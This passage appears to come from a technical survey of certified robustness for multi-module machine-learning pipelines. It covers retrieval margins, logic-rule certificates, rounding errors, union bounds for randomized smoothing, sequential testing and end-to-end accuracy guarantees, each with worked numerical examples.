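The paper's worked example is a seven-layer pipeline that retrieves documents to answer a question.

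| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin | 0.12 | 50 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |
| Margin divided by earlier gains | 0.12 | 50 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The budget is 0.12. The fourth layer's smaller margin of 0.08 does not limit it, because the second layer has a gain of 0 and passes on no change. Budgets of this kind reduce to the tightest single-layer margin, as Koomullil remarks, but only among the layers up to and including the first with zero gain.

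The result also depends on the layers forming a strict chain. In many retrieval systems the language model reads the user's question as well as the documents, so the question can affect the answer both directly and through the retrieved documents. Maloyan describes such a system with three Lipschitz constants, one each for the retriever, the model's response to the documents, and its response to the question. By the triangle inequality, the total gain is at most the retriever's constant times the document constant, plus the question constant. With values of 4, 0.5 and 1, this bound is 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3. If the retrieved documents stay fixed, they contribute nothing to the change in the answer, but the question still affects it directly, so the model's own margin matters even then.

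A bigger problem is that the method used to get the 0.12 would give a less stable encoder a larger margin. The first layer turns the question into an embedding, a vector that the system compares with a vector for each document. Koomullil takes a finite list of rewordings, computes the embedding of each, and records the largest distance from the original, called the drift. If all vectors have length 1, no document's similarity score can change by more than the drift. This bound is sound, but the paper also uses the drift as the layer's margin, and a less stable encoder has a larger drift.

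A document is still retrieved if the drift is smaller than the gap between the document's score and the retrieval threshold. With a threshold of 0.70 and a drift of 0.12, a document that scores 0.85 stays above the threshold, while one that scores 0.80 may not. This comparison is correct in the paper's theorem on similarity thresholds, so the budget formula should use the gap as the retrieval layer's margin.

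The guarantee for text input covers only the declared rewordings. The certificate does not bound how far an unlisted rewording moves the embedding, although an engineer could embed that rewording and measure the distance. No such list covers prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions to the text.

Koomullil also tested whether the drift bound could predict which rewordings change the retrieved documents. The test used 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and 25 meaning-preserving rewordings of each. Koomullil used 70% of each question's rewordings to set the bound and the rest to test it. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.131 with both encoders, against a target of 0.65 set in advance. On 64 longer passages, it was 0.148 with one encoder and 0.137 with the other, against a target of 0.40.

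The bound did not predict which rewordings would change the results, because both those that did and those that did not fell within it. The set of ten retrieved documents changed for 81% to 85% of question–rewording pairs. No valid certificate, however tight its proof, could guarantee an unchanged set for those pairs.

The same experiments also show a limit on what a larger radius could achieve. Every meaning-changing edit moved the embedding further than every harmless rewording for only 30% of the short questions with one encoder and 20% with the other. For the remaining questions, a ball large enough to contain all the harmless rewordings would also contain an edit that should change the answer. For the longer passages, the corresponding figures were 100% and 98%.

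### Passing bounded probabilities into logical rules

Some modules pass on probabilities, which change slightly under almost any perturbation, so the fixed-label argument fails. Using a single gain discards useful detail. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) instead carries a separate interval for each probability. In its "sensing-reasoning" pipeline, neural networks called sensors each estimate the probability of one statement about the input. A reasoning module combines the estimates with logical rules, such as "a stop sign is an octagon".

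The reasoning module is a Markov logic network. It assigns a weight to every possible combination of truth values for the statements, based on the sensors' probabilities and the rules the combination satisfies. The output probability is the total weight of the combinations in which the statement of interest is true, divided by the total weight of all combinations. Certifying against perturbations of size up to C takes three steps.

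1. Smooth each sensor with noise of standard deviation σ. As with a smoothed vote, its probability p then stays between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ).
2. Bound the lowest and highest output of the reasoning module when every sensor's probability may lie anywhere in its interval.
3. Certify the answer if the whole output range lies on one side of 0.5.

Consider a picture of a chair on which a cat sensor gives 0.40 and an animal sensor gives 0.15. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of size 0.25 can raise these to at most 0.60 and 0.30. The cat sensor alone cannot certify "not a cat", because 0.60 is above one half. Now add the rule that every cat is an animal, with the weight of 5.3 that Yang and colleagues use in an illustration. This divides the weight of "cat but not animal" by e^5.3, or about 200. If c and a are the two sensors' probabilities, the output probability of "cat" is

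c·q / (c·q + 1 − c), where q = a + (1 − a)/200.

This rises with both c and a, so its highest possible value is 0.31, at c = 0.60 and a = 0.30. The pipeline therefore certifies an answer that the cat sensor alone could not. The rule would be little help on a picture of a dog, because the animal sensor would correctly give a high probability.

Robustness is harder to check for larger rule sets. Yang and colleagues prove that checking it for a general Markov logic network is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their algorithm assumes that the sums of weights can be computed exactly. It bounds the numerator and denominator of the output probability separately, with adjustable terms that penalise differences between the sensor values used in the two calculations. Every setting of these terms gives a valid bound, so a poor search for the best setting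 loosens the certificate without invalidating it.

The main experiment used 12 types of German road sign, with 3,888 test images. It had 25 sensors, one for each type and 13 for attributes such as shape. The table gives each method's certified accuracy at its best noise level.

| ℓ2 radius | Smoothed classifier without rules | Sensing-reasoning pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 88.4% | 91.0% |
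| 0.50 | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| 1.00 | 61.7% | 62.5% |

The rules help most at small radii, and they make a much larger difference when the noise is too low for the intended attack. At σ = 0.12 and radius 0.5, the ordinary classifier certified nothing, while the pipeline certified 73.2%. The zero is consistent with the sampling cap of about 3.8σ, or 0.46 here. Beyond the cap, we cannot prove that any single sensor's probability stays above one half. Its lower bound may still be about a third, though, and the rules can combine several such bounds into a definite answer. Certifying an image took 5.4 seconds.

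*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, tested 25 sensors on pictures of primates and let the attacker perturb only some of them. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, certified robustness was 82.9% with rules and 47.6% without when the attacker reached 10% of the sensors. When the attacker reached half, the figures fell to 55.8% and 46.4%. These results need more caution because they require an extra assumption about the attacker. If all the sensors read one shared image, a perturbation of that image reaches every sensor.

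The other experiment extracted share prices from news articles, using rules such as one requiring two days' prices to agree with the reported percentage change. With every sensor's confidence reduced by as much as 0.5, certified accuracy was 100% with rules and 94.7% without. Yang and colleagues assumed this limit on the reduction because they had no good way to certify the sensors on text. The result therefore guarantees only the reasoning module, unless someone proves that the limit holds, in which case the guarantee covers the whole pipeline.

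### Chains that agree only approximately

A language model that samples its output has no fixed answer to preserve when a user rewords a request, but its output probabilities may stay nearly the same. In *GenOS*, Priami (2026) gives a rule for chains of such modules, aimed at systems that write code. An engineer first declares which differences do not matter at each interface. For example, two programs might count as equivalent if they return the same results. The distance between two probability distributions is then their total variation over the equivalence classes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set made up of whole classes.

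Each module has a defect, the largest distance between its outputs on two equivalent inputs. For a whole chain,

final distance ≤ initial distance + the sum of the defects.

To see why, we can match the probability that the two input distributions place on the same classes. Matched inputs are equivalent, so their outputs differ by at most the module's defect. The unmatched probability equals the initial distance and adds at most that much to the output distance. Unlike the ℓ2 distance in the enhancer, total variation never grows through a module without a defect, so the errors add without being multiplied by gains.

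Suppose two wordings of a request lead to interpretations at distance 0.01, and the three later modules have defects of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. The final probabilities then differ by at most 0.07, so if one wording leads to an accepted program 90% of the time, the other does so at least 83% of the time. The bound can be exact in the worst case, but it becomes useless in long chains. For example, twenty modules with defects of 0.05 give a bound of 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1 anyway.

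Priami checked the theory on a small sorting task with six hand-written programs, run on all 121 lists of up to four entries drawn from −1, 0 and 1. Three equivalent requests for a sorted copy gave the same probabilities, apart from rounding. A fourth request had a 5% chance of being read as an instruction to sort the original list in place. Its distance from the others was 0.05 after interpretation, 0.0275 after code generation and 0.0050 after checking. The distance fell because the two interpretations often lead to the same kinds of program. Reading the request as "in place" raises the share of programs that alter the original list from 15% to 70%. That is a difference of 0.55, and 5% of it is 0.0275.

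All these probabilities were set by hand, without running a language model. For a real model, the defects would have to be estimated by repeated sampling. By the paper's formula, measuring 100 pairs of requests over five classes to within 0.05, with 99% confidence, takes about 61,000 calls per request. The result would cover only the tested pairs, so an attacker could look for a wording that wasn't tested.

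Certificates of this kind can be combined only if they use the same equivalence at the interface between modules. For example, if a certificate compares programs by their return values, sorting a copy of a list and sorting the original count as equivalent. That certificate cannot be used to certify a later module that depends on the original list.

### When rounding breaks the certificate

Lipschitz certificates usually assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round the result of nearly every operation. Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so no finite gain describes the rounded network. Murray searched for resulting false certificates from an earlier certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which is formally verified and does its own calculations without rounding. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only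 at radii of about two millionths or less, and none among the test images at the usual radii.

An attacker who controls the weights can do much better. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two almost cancel, and biases do not affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier's results barely change. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large intermediate values cause large rounding errors. Test accuracy stayed at 98.3%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, the search found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the certificates issued.

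To account for rounding error, the gap between the top score and each rival must exceed the Lipschitz constant times the radius, plus a bound on the rounding error at the original input, plus a bound on the rounding error that holds at every input in the ball. Murray computes these bounds layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly its own gain and then adds new rounding error. The corrected check rejected every false certificate that the searches had found.

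On the untampered digit classifier, this lowered the share of certified images only from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, because the rounding bound grows with the size of the input and CIFAR-10 images are large compared with the certified radius. Measurements from a higher-precision run of the same network tightened the bound and raised the share to 33.0%.

The same correction applies to a chain of modules. If rounding can move the enhancer's output by up to 0.01 anywhere in the ball, the outputs for two scans can differ by up to 4‖δ‖ + 0.02. To keep this below the cropper's radius of 0.8, ‖δ‖ must be below (0.8 − 0.02)/4, so the pipeline's certified radius drops from 0.2 to 0.195.

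## Combining the sampling confidence of several certificates

The rules for radii assume that every certificate is true, but a certificate from randomized smoothing is false with probability up to α. The combined radius of 0.35 for the scanned form depends on three such certificates all being true.

### The union bound and its proof

Suppose a pipeline has K certificates, and the k-th is false with probability at most αₖ. Let N be the number of false certificates. N is a sum of K terms, each equal to 1 if its certificate is false and 0 otherwise. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

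expected N ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K.

If any certificate is false, N is at least 1, so the probability that at least one is false is at most the expected value of N. All K certificates therefore hold with probability at least 1 − (α₁ + … + α_K), or 1 − Kα if every module uses the same α. For the scanned form, this lower bound is 99.7%.

The proof holds even when the errors depend on each other, because expected values still add. The office can therefore make one batch of 100,000 noisy copies of the scan and run all three modules on it. The modules can also share the small first batch that CERTIFY uses to pick a candidate class, as long as it stays separate from the large one.

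Knowing that the errors were independent would lower the bound only from 0.003 to 0.002997. Dependence can make a bigger difference. If the three certificates were always false together, the actual probability that at least one is false would be 0.001.

Each certificate is also somewhat conservative. Overestimating the vote makes a radius false only if the inflated radius exceeds the module's true radius, which it often does not. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that the Clopper–Pearson bound is itself conservative. If the true vote is above α^(1/n), the bound can never exceed it, so the chance of error is zero. Voráček gives a version that uses one extra random number to make the chance of error exactly α, which yields slightly larger radii on average.

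### Splitting a fixed budget

An engineer who wants a total error probability of α can give each of K modules an error probability of α/K. The table shows how this reduces the certified radius when α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5. Each entry is the largest radius a module can certify, which it reaches only if every noisy copy gets the same class.

| Certificates covered | α for each | 100,000 samples | 1,000 samples | 100 samples |
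|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.91 | 1.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.00033 | 1.89 | 1.21 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 1.87 | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| 3 million | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.76 | 1.01 | 0.43 |

Dividing α among K modules requires few extra samples because the radius depends on α only through its logarithm. With unanimous votes, the lower bound on the vote is (α/K)^(1/n), so n has to grow in proportion to ln(K/α) to keep the bound unchanged. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, give the required number of samples as n(1 − log_α K), where n is the number needed when K = 1. At α = 0.001, three modules need 16% more samples than one, and ten need 33% more.

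Votes that are not unanimous behave similarly. The signature detector's radius of 0.350 corresponds to about 76.2% of 100,000 votes, and dividing α by three lowers it to 0.349. With the same share of only 1,000 votes, the radius would be 0.289 before dividing α and 0.282 after, so reducing the sample lowers the radius far more than covering two extra modules does.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) applies the split on a much larger scale. A circuit is the part of a neural network responsible for some behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles, and researchers find it by running the network on a set of examples. The paper repeats this search on random subsets of the examples, and each run votes on which components belong to the circuit. A component is certified as part of the circuit if its share of the vote is provably above a threshold τ, and it then stays in the circuit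 under a limited number of changes to the examples.

One of their networks, ResNet-101, has 3,840 candidate components. Using α = 0.001 for each would allow up to 3.84 false decisions on average, so the union bound would give no guarantee for the whole circuit. With α/3,840 for each, all the certified decisions are correct with probability at least 99.9%. Anani and colleagues calculate that this takes 53 samples for τ = 0.7 and 154 for τ = 0.9 if the votes are unanimous, about twice as many as certifying a single component. This matches the formula above, since ln(3,840/0.001) is 2.2 times ln(1/0.001). Every run votes on all 3,840 components, so their errors are not independent, but the union bound doesn't require independence.

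The modules need not get equal shares of the budget. A module with a deterministic certificate needs none, and an engineer can give more to the module that usually has the smallest radius. But the engineer has to fix the shares before anyone looks at the samples.

### The vote taken at run time

CERTIFY's guarantee applies to the ideal smoothed classifier g, but a deployed module can only estimate g's vote. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) stress in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* that the practical version takes a new random vote at each call, so it may give different answers to the same input. Near g's decision boundary, the practical version's answer is close to a coin toss.

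Suppose the office certifies a clean form and later receives an altered copy within the certified radius. The certificate guarantees that g gives the same answer for both, but the module still has to find that answer by voting on noisy versions of the altered copy. Cohen and colleagues' PREDICT procedure compares the counts of the two leading classes and computes the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. If this probability is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. It returns a class other than g's with probability at most α. With 100 noisy copies, two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns the leading class only if it has at least 67 votes.

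Each module call therefore adds its own error probability. For one altered copy, three certificates and three votes add up to 0.006. If an attacker submits 1,000 altered copies, the votes alone contribute up to 3, so the bound guarantees nothing about all the copies together. Using an α of one in a million for each vote reduces this contribution to 0.003, and the leader then needs 75 of 100 votes.

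The office could avoid the second vote by running CERTIFY on every form and using the class that CERTIFY returns, because a single α covers both the class and the radius. But this could take much longer. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, certifying an image took 110 seconds, while PREDICT with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds.

PREDICT runs faster with fewer samples but abstains more often. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 samples were on images that g would have classified wrongly, so accuracy was only four points lower than with 10,000. In a pipeline that needs every module to answer, abstentions add up as errors do, so three modules that each abstain on 12% of inputs could leave up to 36% without a final answer.

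Abstentions become much more common under attack. The signature detector has a certified vote of 75.8%, and a perturbation of size 0.25 can reduce this to 57.9%, which is still a majority, as the certificate guarantees. In that worst case, PREDICT would answer only about 4% of the time with 100 samples, compared with about 96% with 1,000. Returning the plain majority of 100 votes would avoid abstentions but would be wrong about 5% of the time. An office that wants answers as well as safety near the edge of the radius has to use more samples in service or promise a smaller radius.

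Maho and colleagues also attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers with three methods that use only the returned class. The perturbations that succeeded were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii, which suggests that the radii were very conservative in practice. Using fewer samples made the attacks harder, because the random answers interfered with the search for the boundary between classes. However, the attacks assumed a fixed boundary, and an attack designed for random answers might do better.

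Park and colleagues' trained network avoids the run-time vote. Its certificate uses the union bound to split α into two shares. One covers the noise samples used in calibration, and the other covers the network's tendency to overestimate the vote. If the resulting radius is positive, the network's answer also matches g's, and this adds nothing to the error probability. But the guarantee is an average over ordinary inputs, so it does not cover an attacker's altered copy.

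### Guarantees over many inputs

If three modules each certify a million forms with α = 0.001, there are three million certificates, and the expected number of false ones is at most 3,000. This follows from the first step of the union-bound proof and does not require independence. The second step bounds the probability of at least one false certificate by 3,000, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

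To promise that all three million certificates hold with probability 99.9%, the office would have to set α to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each. As the last row of the table shows, this lowers the largest certifiable radius from 1.91 to 1.76 with 100,000 samples, and from 0.75 to 0.43 with 100 samples. The stronger promise is therefore practical for anyone who already uses large samples. Votes taken in service would need a similar reduction in α.

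The actual number of false certificates can exceed a limit on the expected number. If the office draws fresh noise for every form, however, the errors on different forms are independent and the count stays close to its mean. Bernstein's inequality, which Cohen and colleagues use to correct certified accuracy, then limits each module to about 1,130 false certificates. With probability 99.9%, the three modules together have fewer than 3,400, even if they share noise on each form.

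Suppose instead that the office saves time by reusing one set of noise samples for all the forms. The expected number of false certificates is still at most 3,000, but the errors may now occur together. In the extreme case, a module would have no false certificates 99.9% of the time and a million the other 0.1%. Park and colleagues' method has a similar weakness because it uses the same calibration set for every input, so an unlucky set can affect many certificates.

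A small α limits how often a false certificate appears among all inputs, but it does not limit the share of issued certificates that are false. Suppose a module's true radius reaches 0.25 on only 10,000 of the million forms. The procedure may then issue up to 990 false certificates at that radius on average, alongside at most 10,000 true ones, so about 9% of those issued could be false. Lowering α helps here too. With α at one in a million, the expected number of false certificates is below 1.

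### Choosing and stopping after seeing the samples

The bound on a certificate's error assumes a single test with a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose a form's true radius is slightly below 0.25 and someone reruns CERTIFY until it certifies 0.25. Each run can falsely certify that radius with probability up to 0.001, so the chance of a false certificate can reach 63% after 1,000 runs. Adding more samples to a failed test is also invalid because, as Voráček notes, the first test has already used up the allowed error probability.

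Checking after every new sample is even worse. If the true vote is exactly at the required level, random fluctuations will eventually push an ordinary lower bound above it, however small α is. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the same fault in choosing a model's settings and calls it p-hacking, which means repeating or extending a test until it gives the desired result.

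Choosing the noise level can also raise the error probability. An engineer who certifies a form at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and reports the largest radius has run three tests, any of which may be wrong, so the error probability is up to 3α. The engineer can instead run each test at α/3, or choose a level using a pilot batch and certify with fresh samples. Neither fix is enough if σ varies from form to form, because the smoothing formula requires the same σ for the original and the altered input. The choice of σ then needs its own certificate, as in Sun and colleagues' selector.

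Staged certification can stop early without losing the guarantee. Horváth and colleagues fix a target radius and s sample sizes in advance, pick a candidate class, and do the following at each stage.

1. Draw fresh samples and compute a lower bound on the vote with error probability α/s.
2. If the lower bound gives at least the target radius, certify and stop.
3. If an upper bound on the vote shows that the target is out of reach, abstain and stop.
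4. Otherwise go to the next stage, or abstain if this was the last.

By the union bound, the chance that any stage certifies falsely is at most s × α/s = α. The upper bound in step 3 has a separate error probability, β, because a mistake there only loses a valid certificate. Horváth and colleagues use stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples. The last stage has 120,000 rather than 100,000 to offset dividing α by four, as their formula requires.

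On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and a target radius of 0.25, one classifier finished 75% of images in the first stage and sent only 3% to the last, which reduced the average number of samples twentyfold. The largest reduction was 55-fold, for a group of ten networks whose scores were averaged. At a target radius of 0.75, the single classifier's reduction fell to about sixfold. Even unanimous votes can't certify that radius with 100 or 1,000 samples, so the first two stages can only reject images.

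Voráček removes the last stage with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − α. One construction updates the bound whenever the number of samples reaches a power of two, and allots the update at 2ᵏ samples an error probability of α/(k(k+1)). These probabilities sum to α even if the sampling never ends, because 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1) and consecutive terms cancel. Each update uses all the samples so far, which is valid because the union bound holds for dependent tests.

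Another construction uses a hypothetical gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each vote, at odds that would be fair if the true vote share were p. If p is correct, the gambler's expected wealth never grows, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The procedure can therefore rule out p whenever the wealth reaches 1/α. Being able to stop at any time requires more samples. To certify a vote share of 75.8% at α = 0.001, a fixed-size test needs 25 unanimous votes, and Voráček's betting rule needs 34.

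Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 by measuring the average number of samples needed to decide whether an image could be certified at a given radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues' stages | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Updates at powers of two | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

Similar tests now appear outside randomized smoothing. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, use betting to certify the reliability of pipelines of language-model agents, which operators tend to monitor continuously. With a nominal error rate of 5%, their test gave false certificates at most 4.71% of the time. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) applies betting to majority votes over a language model's answers. Its test splits α among the candidate answers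 in the order they first appear, so it doesn't need a separate batch to pick the candidate. The test certifies that the model gives a particular answer more often than a set threshold, not that the answer is correct.

The office can run one confidence sequence for each of the pipeline's three modules, each with error probability α/3. All the bounds then hold at every sample size with probability at least 1 − α, so the office can use the results so far to choose which module to sample next. If the signature detector has the smallest radius after 1,000 samples, the office can give it all the remaining samples, since only a better bound on its vote would raise the pipeline's certified radius.

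## Turning module error rates into an end-to-end accuracy guarantee

An answer can be wrong even when its certificate is true, because a module may return the same wrong answer everywhere within its certified radius. To promise that the pipeline will be right on a given share of forms, the office needs the modules' error rates.

At a radius r, a module's error rate ε(r) is one minus its certified accuracy, which *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) defines as a probability over inputs from a stated distribution. If no module fails on a form, all the outputs are correct and certified to r. The final answer is then correct too, and by the minimum rule no perturbation smaller than r changes it. The union bound limits the share of forms on which at least one module fails, so

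certified accuracy of the pipeline at r ≥ 1 − (ε₁(r) + … + ε_K(r)).

With the office's error rates of 5%, 3% and 1% at radius 0.25, this is the 91% found earlier.

All the rates must refer to the same radius r on the original scan, so each later module in a chain needs a radius on its own input equal to r times the product of the earlier modules' gains. To certify the chain of enhancer, cropper and code reader to 0.1, the office should use the enhancer's error rate at 0.1, the cropper's at 0.4 and the code reader's at 0.2.

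### Radius, confidence and accuracy in one theorem

Suppose that K modules read the same input, that their radii use the same norm, and that the final answer depends only on their outputs and is correct when they are. On any fixed input, module k receives a false certificate with probability at most αₖ. On a random input from a distribution D, with fresh noise, it fails at radius r with probability εₖ. Then:

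1. If all the certificates on an input are true, no perturbation smaller than the smallest certified radius changes the final answer.
2. On any fixed input, all the certificates are true with probability at least 1 − (α₁ + … + α_K).
3. On a share of at least (1 − (ε₁ + … + ε_K) − α)/(1 − α) of inputs from D, the final answer is correct and stays correct under every perturbation smaller than r. Here α is the largest of the αₖ.

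Earlier sections proved the first two parts. For the third, let z be the share of inputs on which the pipeline is actually correct and robust to r. On any other input, at least one module is wrong or can change its output within r. The sampling procedure passes such a module with probability at most α, as Cohen and colleagues observe in deriving their correction for certified accuracy. The share of inputs on which all modules pass is therefore at most z + α(1 − z). By the sum rule, that share is also at least 1 − (ε₁ + … + ε_K), and rearranging gives the result.

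For the office, the theorem gives a radius of 0.35 with 99.7% confidence on the form in the worked example, and an accuracy of 90.99% at radius 0.25 over all forms in the stream. The 99.7% accounts only for sampling noise on that one form, and the 90.99% is an average over forms, so neither figure is a guarantee against an attacker who submits a form that a module already misreads.

The office can see the radii on an incoming form but not whether the outputs are correct. Even so, among the forms that all three modules certify to 0.25, at most 9% have a wrong output. In the worst case, every form is certified and 9% of the forms have a wrong output.

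### The range that the error rates allow

The three error rates alone do not determine how often all the modules succeed together. If no two modules fail on the same form, all three succeed on 91% of forms. If the code reader and the signature detector fail only on forms where the classifier also fails, all three succeed on 95%. The pipeline's final answer may be correct more often than all three modules succeed, because some answers, such as the return of an unsigned form, can be correct even when another module fails.

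Assuming independent failures would raise the guarantee by only 0.2 points, to 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99, or 91.2%. This higher figure would be false if the failures tended to fall on different forms.

The range widens as modules are added. *GraphFlow* (2026), which describes an architecture for automated workflows, reports that 97.08% of attempts to create an order in a health-records system succeeded. The table applies this rate to workflows of five and ten such calls. It also includes a pipeline of twenty modules that each succeed 95% of the time.

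| Pipeline | Failures never coincide | Independent failures | Failures coincide as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office's three modules | 91.0% | 91.2% | 95.0% |
| Five calls at 97.08% | 85.4% | 86.2% | 97.1% |
| Ten calls at 97.08% | 70.8% | 74.4% | 97.1% |
| Twenty modules at 95% | 0% | 35.8% | 95.0% |

With twenty modules, the sum rule guarantees nothing, since twenty error rates of 5% add up to 100%. A guarantee of 91% end-to-end accuracy would require each module to succeed on 99.55% of inputs. *GraphFlow* presents the independence figures as an illustrative upper bound, but ten calls could all succeed much more than 74% of the time if most failures came from occasional outages that stopped all ten calls at once.

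Errors at different stages of a real pipeline can be close to independent or far from it. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, tested a three-stage system that finds names in text, links each name to a database entry and assigns it a type. Kotte used conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from held-out calibration examples so that a new example's score stays within it with a chosen probability. With each stage set to 90%, the union bound guarantees that all three succeed at least 70% of the time, and independence would give 72.9%, but the measured rate was 86.5%. Dividing a 10% error budget equally among the stages raised the guarantee to 90% and the measured rate to 93.4%. In a synthetic six-stage version with each stage set to 90%, all six succeeded about 53% of the time, as independence predicts.

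### What counts as a failure

The sum rule bounds only the failures the engineer counts, which may not be the ones that matter. In Kotte's implementation, each stage's score depends on the model's confidence in its top prediction, not on the probability it gives to the correct label. A stage therefore counts as a success whenever it is confident enough, even if it is wrong. The 93.4% is the share of inputs on which all three stages were confident enough, so it does not bound the share of wrong answers.

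In a chain, an engineer should measure a later module's error rate on correct upstream inputs. Suppose the cropper picks the wrong box on 4% of forms, and the code reader would misread 3% of forms if it always received the right box. The code can be wrong only if one of these failures occurs, so the chain is right on at least 93% of forms. If the engineer instead tests the code reader on whatever the cropper sends, its error rate already includes the cropper's mistakes and may be about 7%. Adding the cropper's 4% would count those mistakes twice and give a guarantee of 89%, which is valid but unnecessarily low.

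*TRAQ* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for a system that answers questions from retrieved passages. The retriever returns a set of passages that includes the most relevant one with probability at least, say, 95%. A language model then produces a set of possible answers for each passage, and the set for the most relevant passage contains a correct answer with probability at least 95%. The system returns the answers from all the passages together, so it doesn't need to know which passage is most relevant. The combined set lacks a correct answer only if at least one of the two modules fails, which happens at most 10% of the time.

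Multiplying success rates is also valid without assuming independence if each module's error rate is measured only on inputs where all the earlier modules succeeded, as Li (2026) proves in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*. If the office's 3% for the code reader came from forms that the classifier got right, and the 1% for the signature detector from forms that both other modules got right, the guarantee would be 91.2%.

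*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that solve problems in steps. A checker accepts or rejects each result, and the model retries a rejected step up to a fixed number of times. In the paper's example, a task has 100 steps with up to 12 attempts each. The checker rejects half of all attempts, and at most 0.02% of the results it accepts are wrong. Each step then succeeds with probability at least (1 − 0.5¹²) × 0.9998, and all 100 succeed with probability above 95.6%.

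Allowing more attempts makes a step less likely to run out of them, but it does not make an accepted result more reliable. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy over 100 steps requires that at most about one in 1,950 accepted results be wrong, however many retries the system allows. Liu and colleagues also require the error limits to hold at every correct state that earlier steps might produce, so an average over separately written test problems is not enough. The same issue arises with the cropper, because different boxes may contain the whole code. If the engineer tests the code reader only on neat, hand-drawn boxes, it may have a higher error rate on the cropper's acceptable but untidy ones.

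Filtering the test data can make the sum of the three error rates too low. Suppose someone removed faded forms before measuring the code reader's 3% error rate. If such forms make up 10% of real traffic and the code reader fails on half of them, its true error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 50%, or 7.7%. The sum becomes 13.7%, so the pipeline's certified accuracy could be as low as 86.3%, below the promised 91%.

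For the TRAQ experiments, Li and colleagues kept only 1,000 questions per dataset, all ones for which the retriever could find the relevant passage in its top 20 results and the language model could produce a correct answer in 30 attempts. Their theorem assumes both conditions. If only 80% of a deployed system's questions met them, a 90% guarantee on those questions would amount to 72% overall. The experiments also counted a response as correct if its Rouge-1 score, which measures the words it shares with the reference answer, was above 0.3, so a wrong response could be counted as correct.

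### Correcting for a finite test set

So far we have treated the error rates as known, but the office can only estimate them from a sample. Suppose it tests the three modules on 1,000 forms and counts 50, 30 and 10 failures. It needs an upper limit on each true error rate, with 95% confidence that all three limits hold. The union bound guarantees this if each limit has at most a third of a 5% chance of being too low.

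A simple method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For K modules, n test inputs and a joint chance of error δ, Li adds the following margin to each measured rate:

√(ln(K/δ)/(2n)).

With K = 3, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the margin is 4.5 percentage points per module. The three margins total 13.6 points and lower the guarantee from 91% to about 77%.

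The Clopper–Pearson bound, used earlier for noise samples, is much tighter here than Hoeffding's. It gives upper limits of about 6.7%, 4.4% and 1.9%, which add up to 13.0%, so the guaranteed end-to-end accuracy is at least 87.0%. Hoeffding's bound is looser because its margin is the same for every error rate, although counts of rare failures vary much less than counts of common ones. For the signature detector, the margin is 0.9 percentage points with Clopper–Pearson and 4.5 with Hoeffding.

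The next table shows the guarantee for different sample sizes, with measured error rates of 5%, 3% and 1% each time.

| Test forms | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.1% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 77.4% | 87.0% |
| 10,000 | 86.7% | 89.9% |

As with noise samples, the office may test all three modules on the same forms, and it could then also measure how often failures coincide, which can tighten the guarantee. If it examines five radii and picks one afterwards, it needs fifteen valid limits (three modules at five radii), each with an error probability of δ/15. The correction for false certificates, from the third part of the theorem, lowers the 87.0% by less than 0.02 percentage points.

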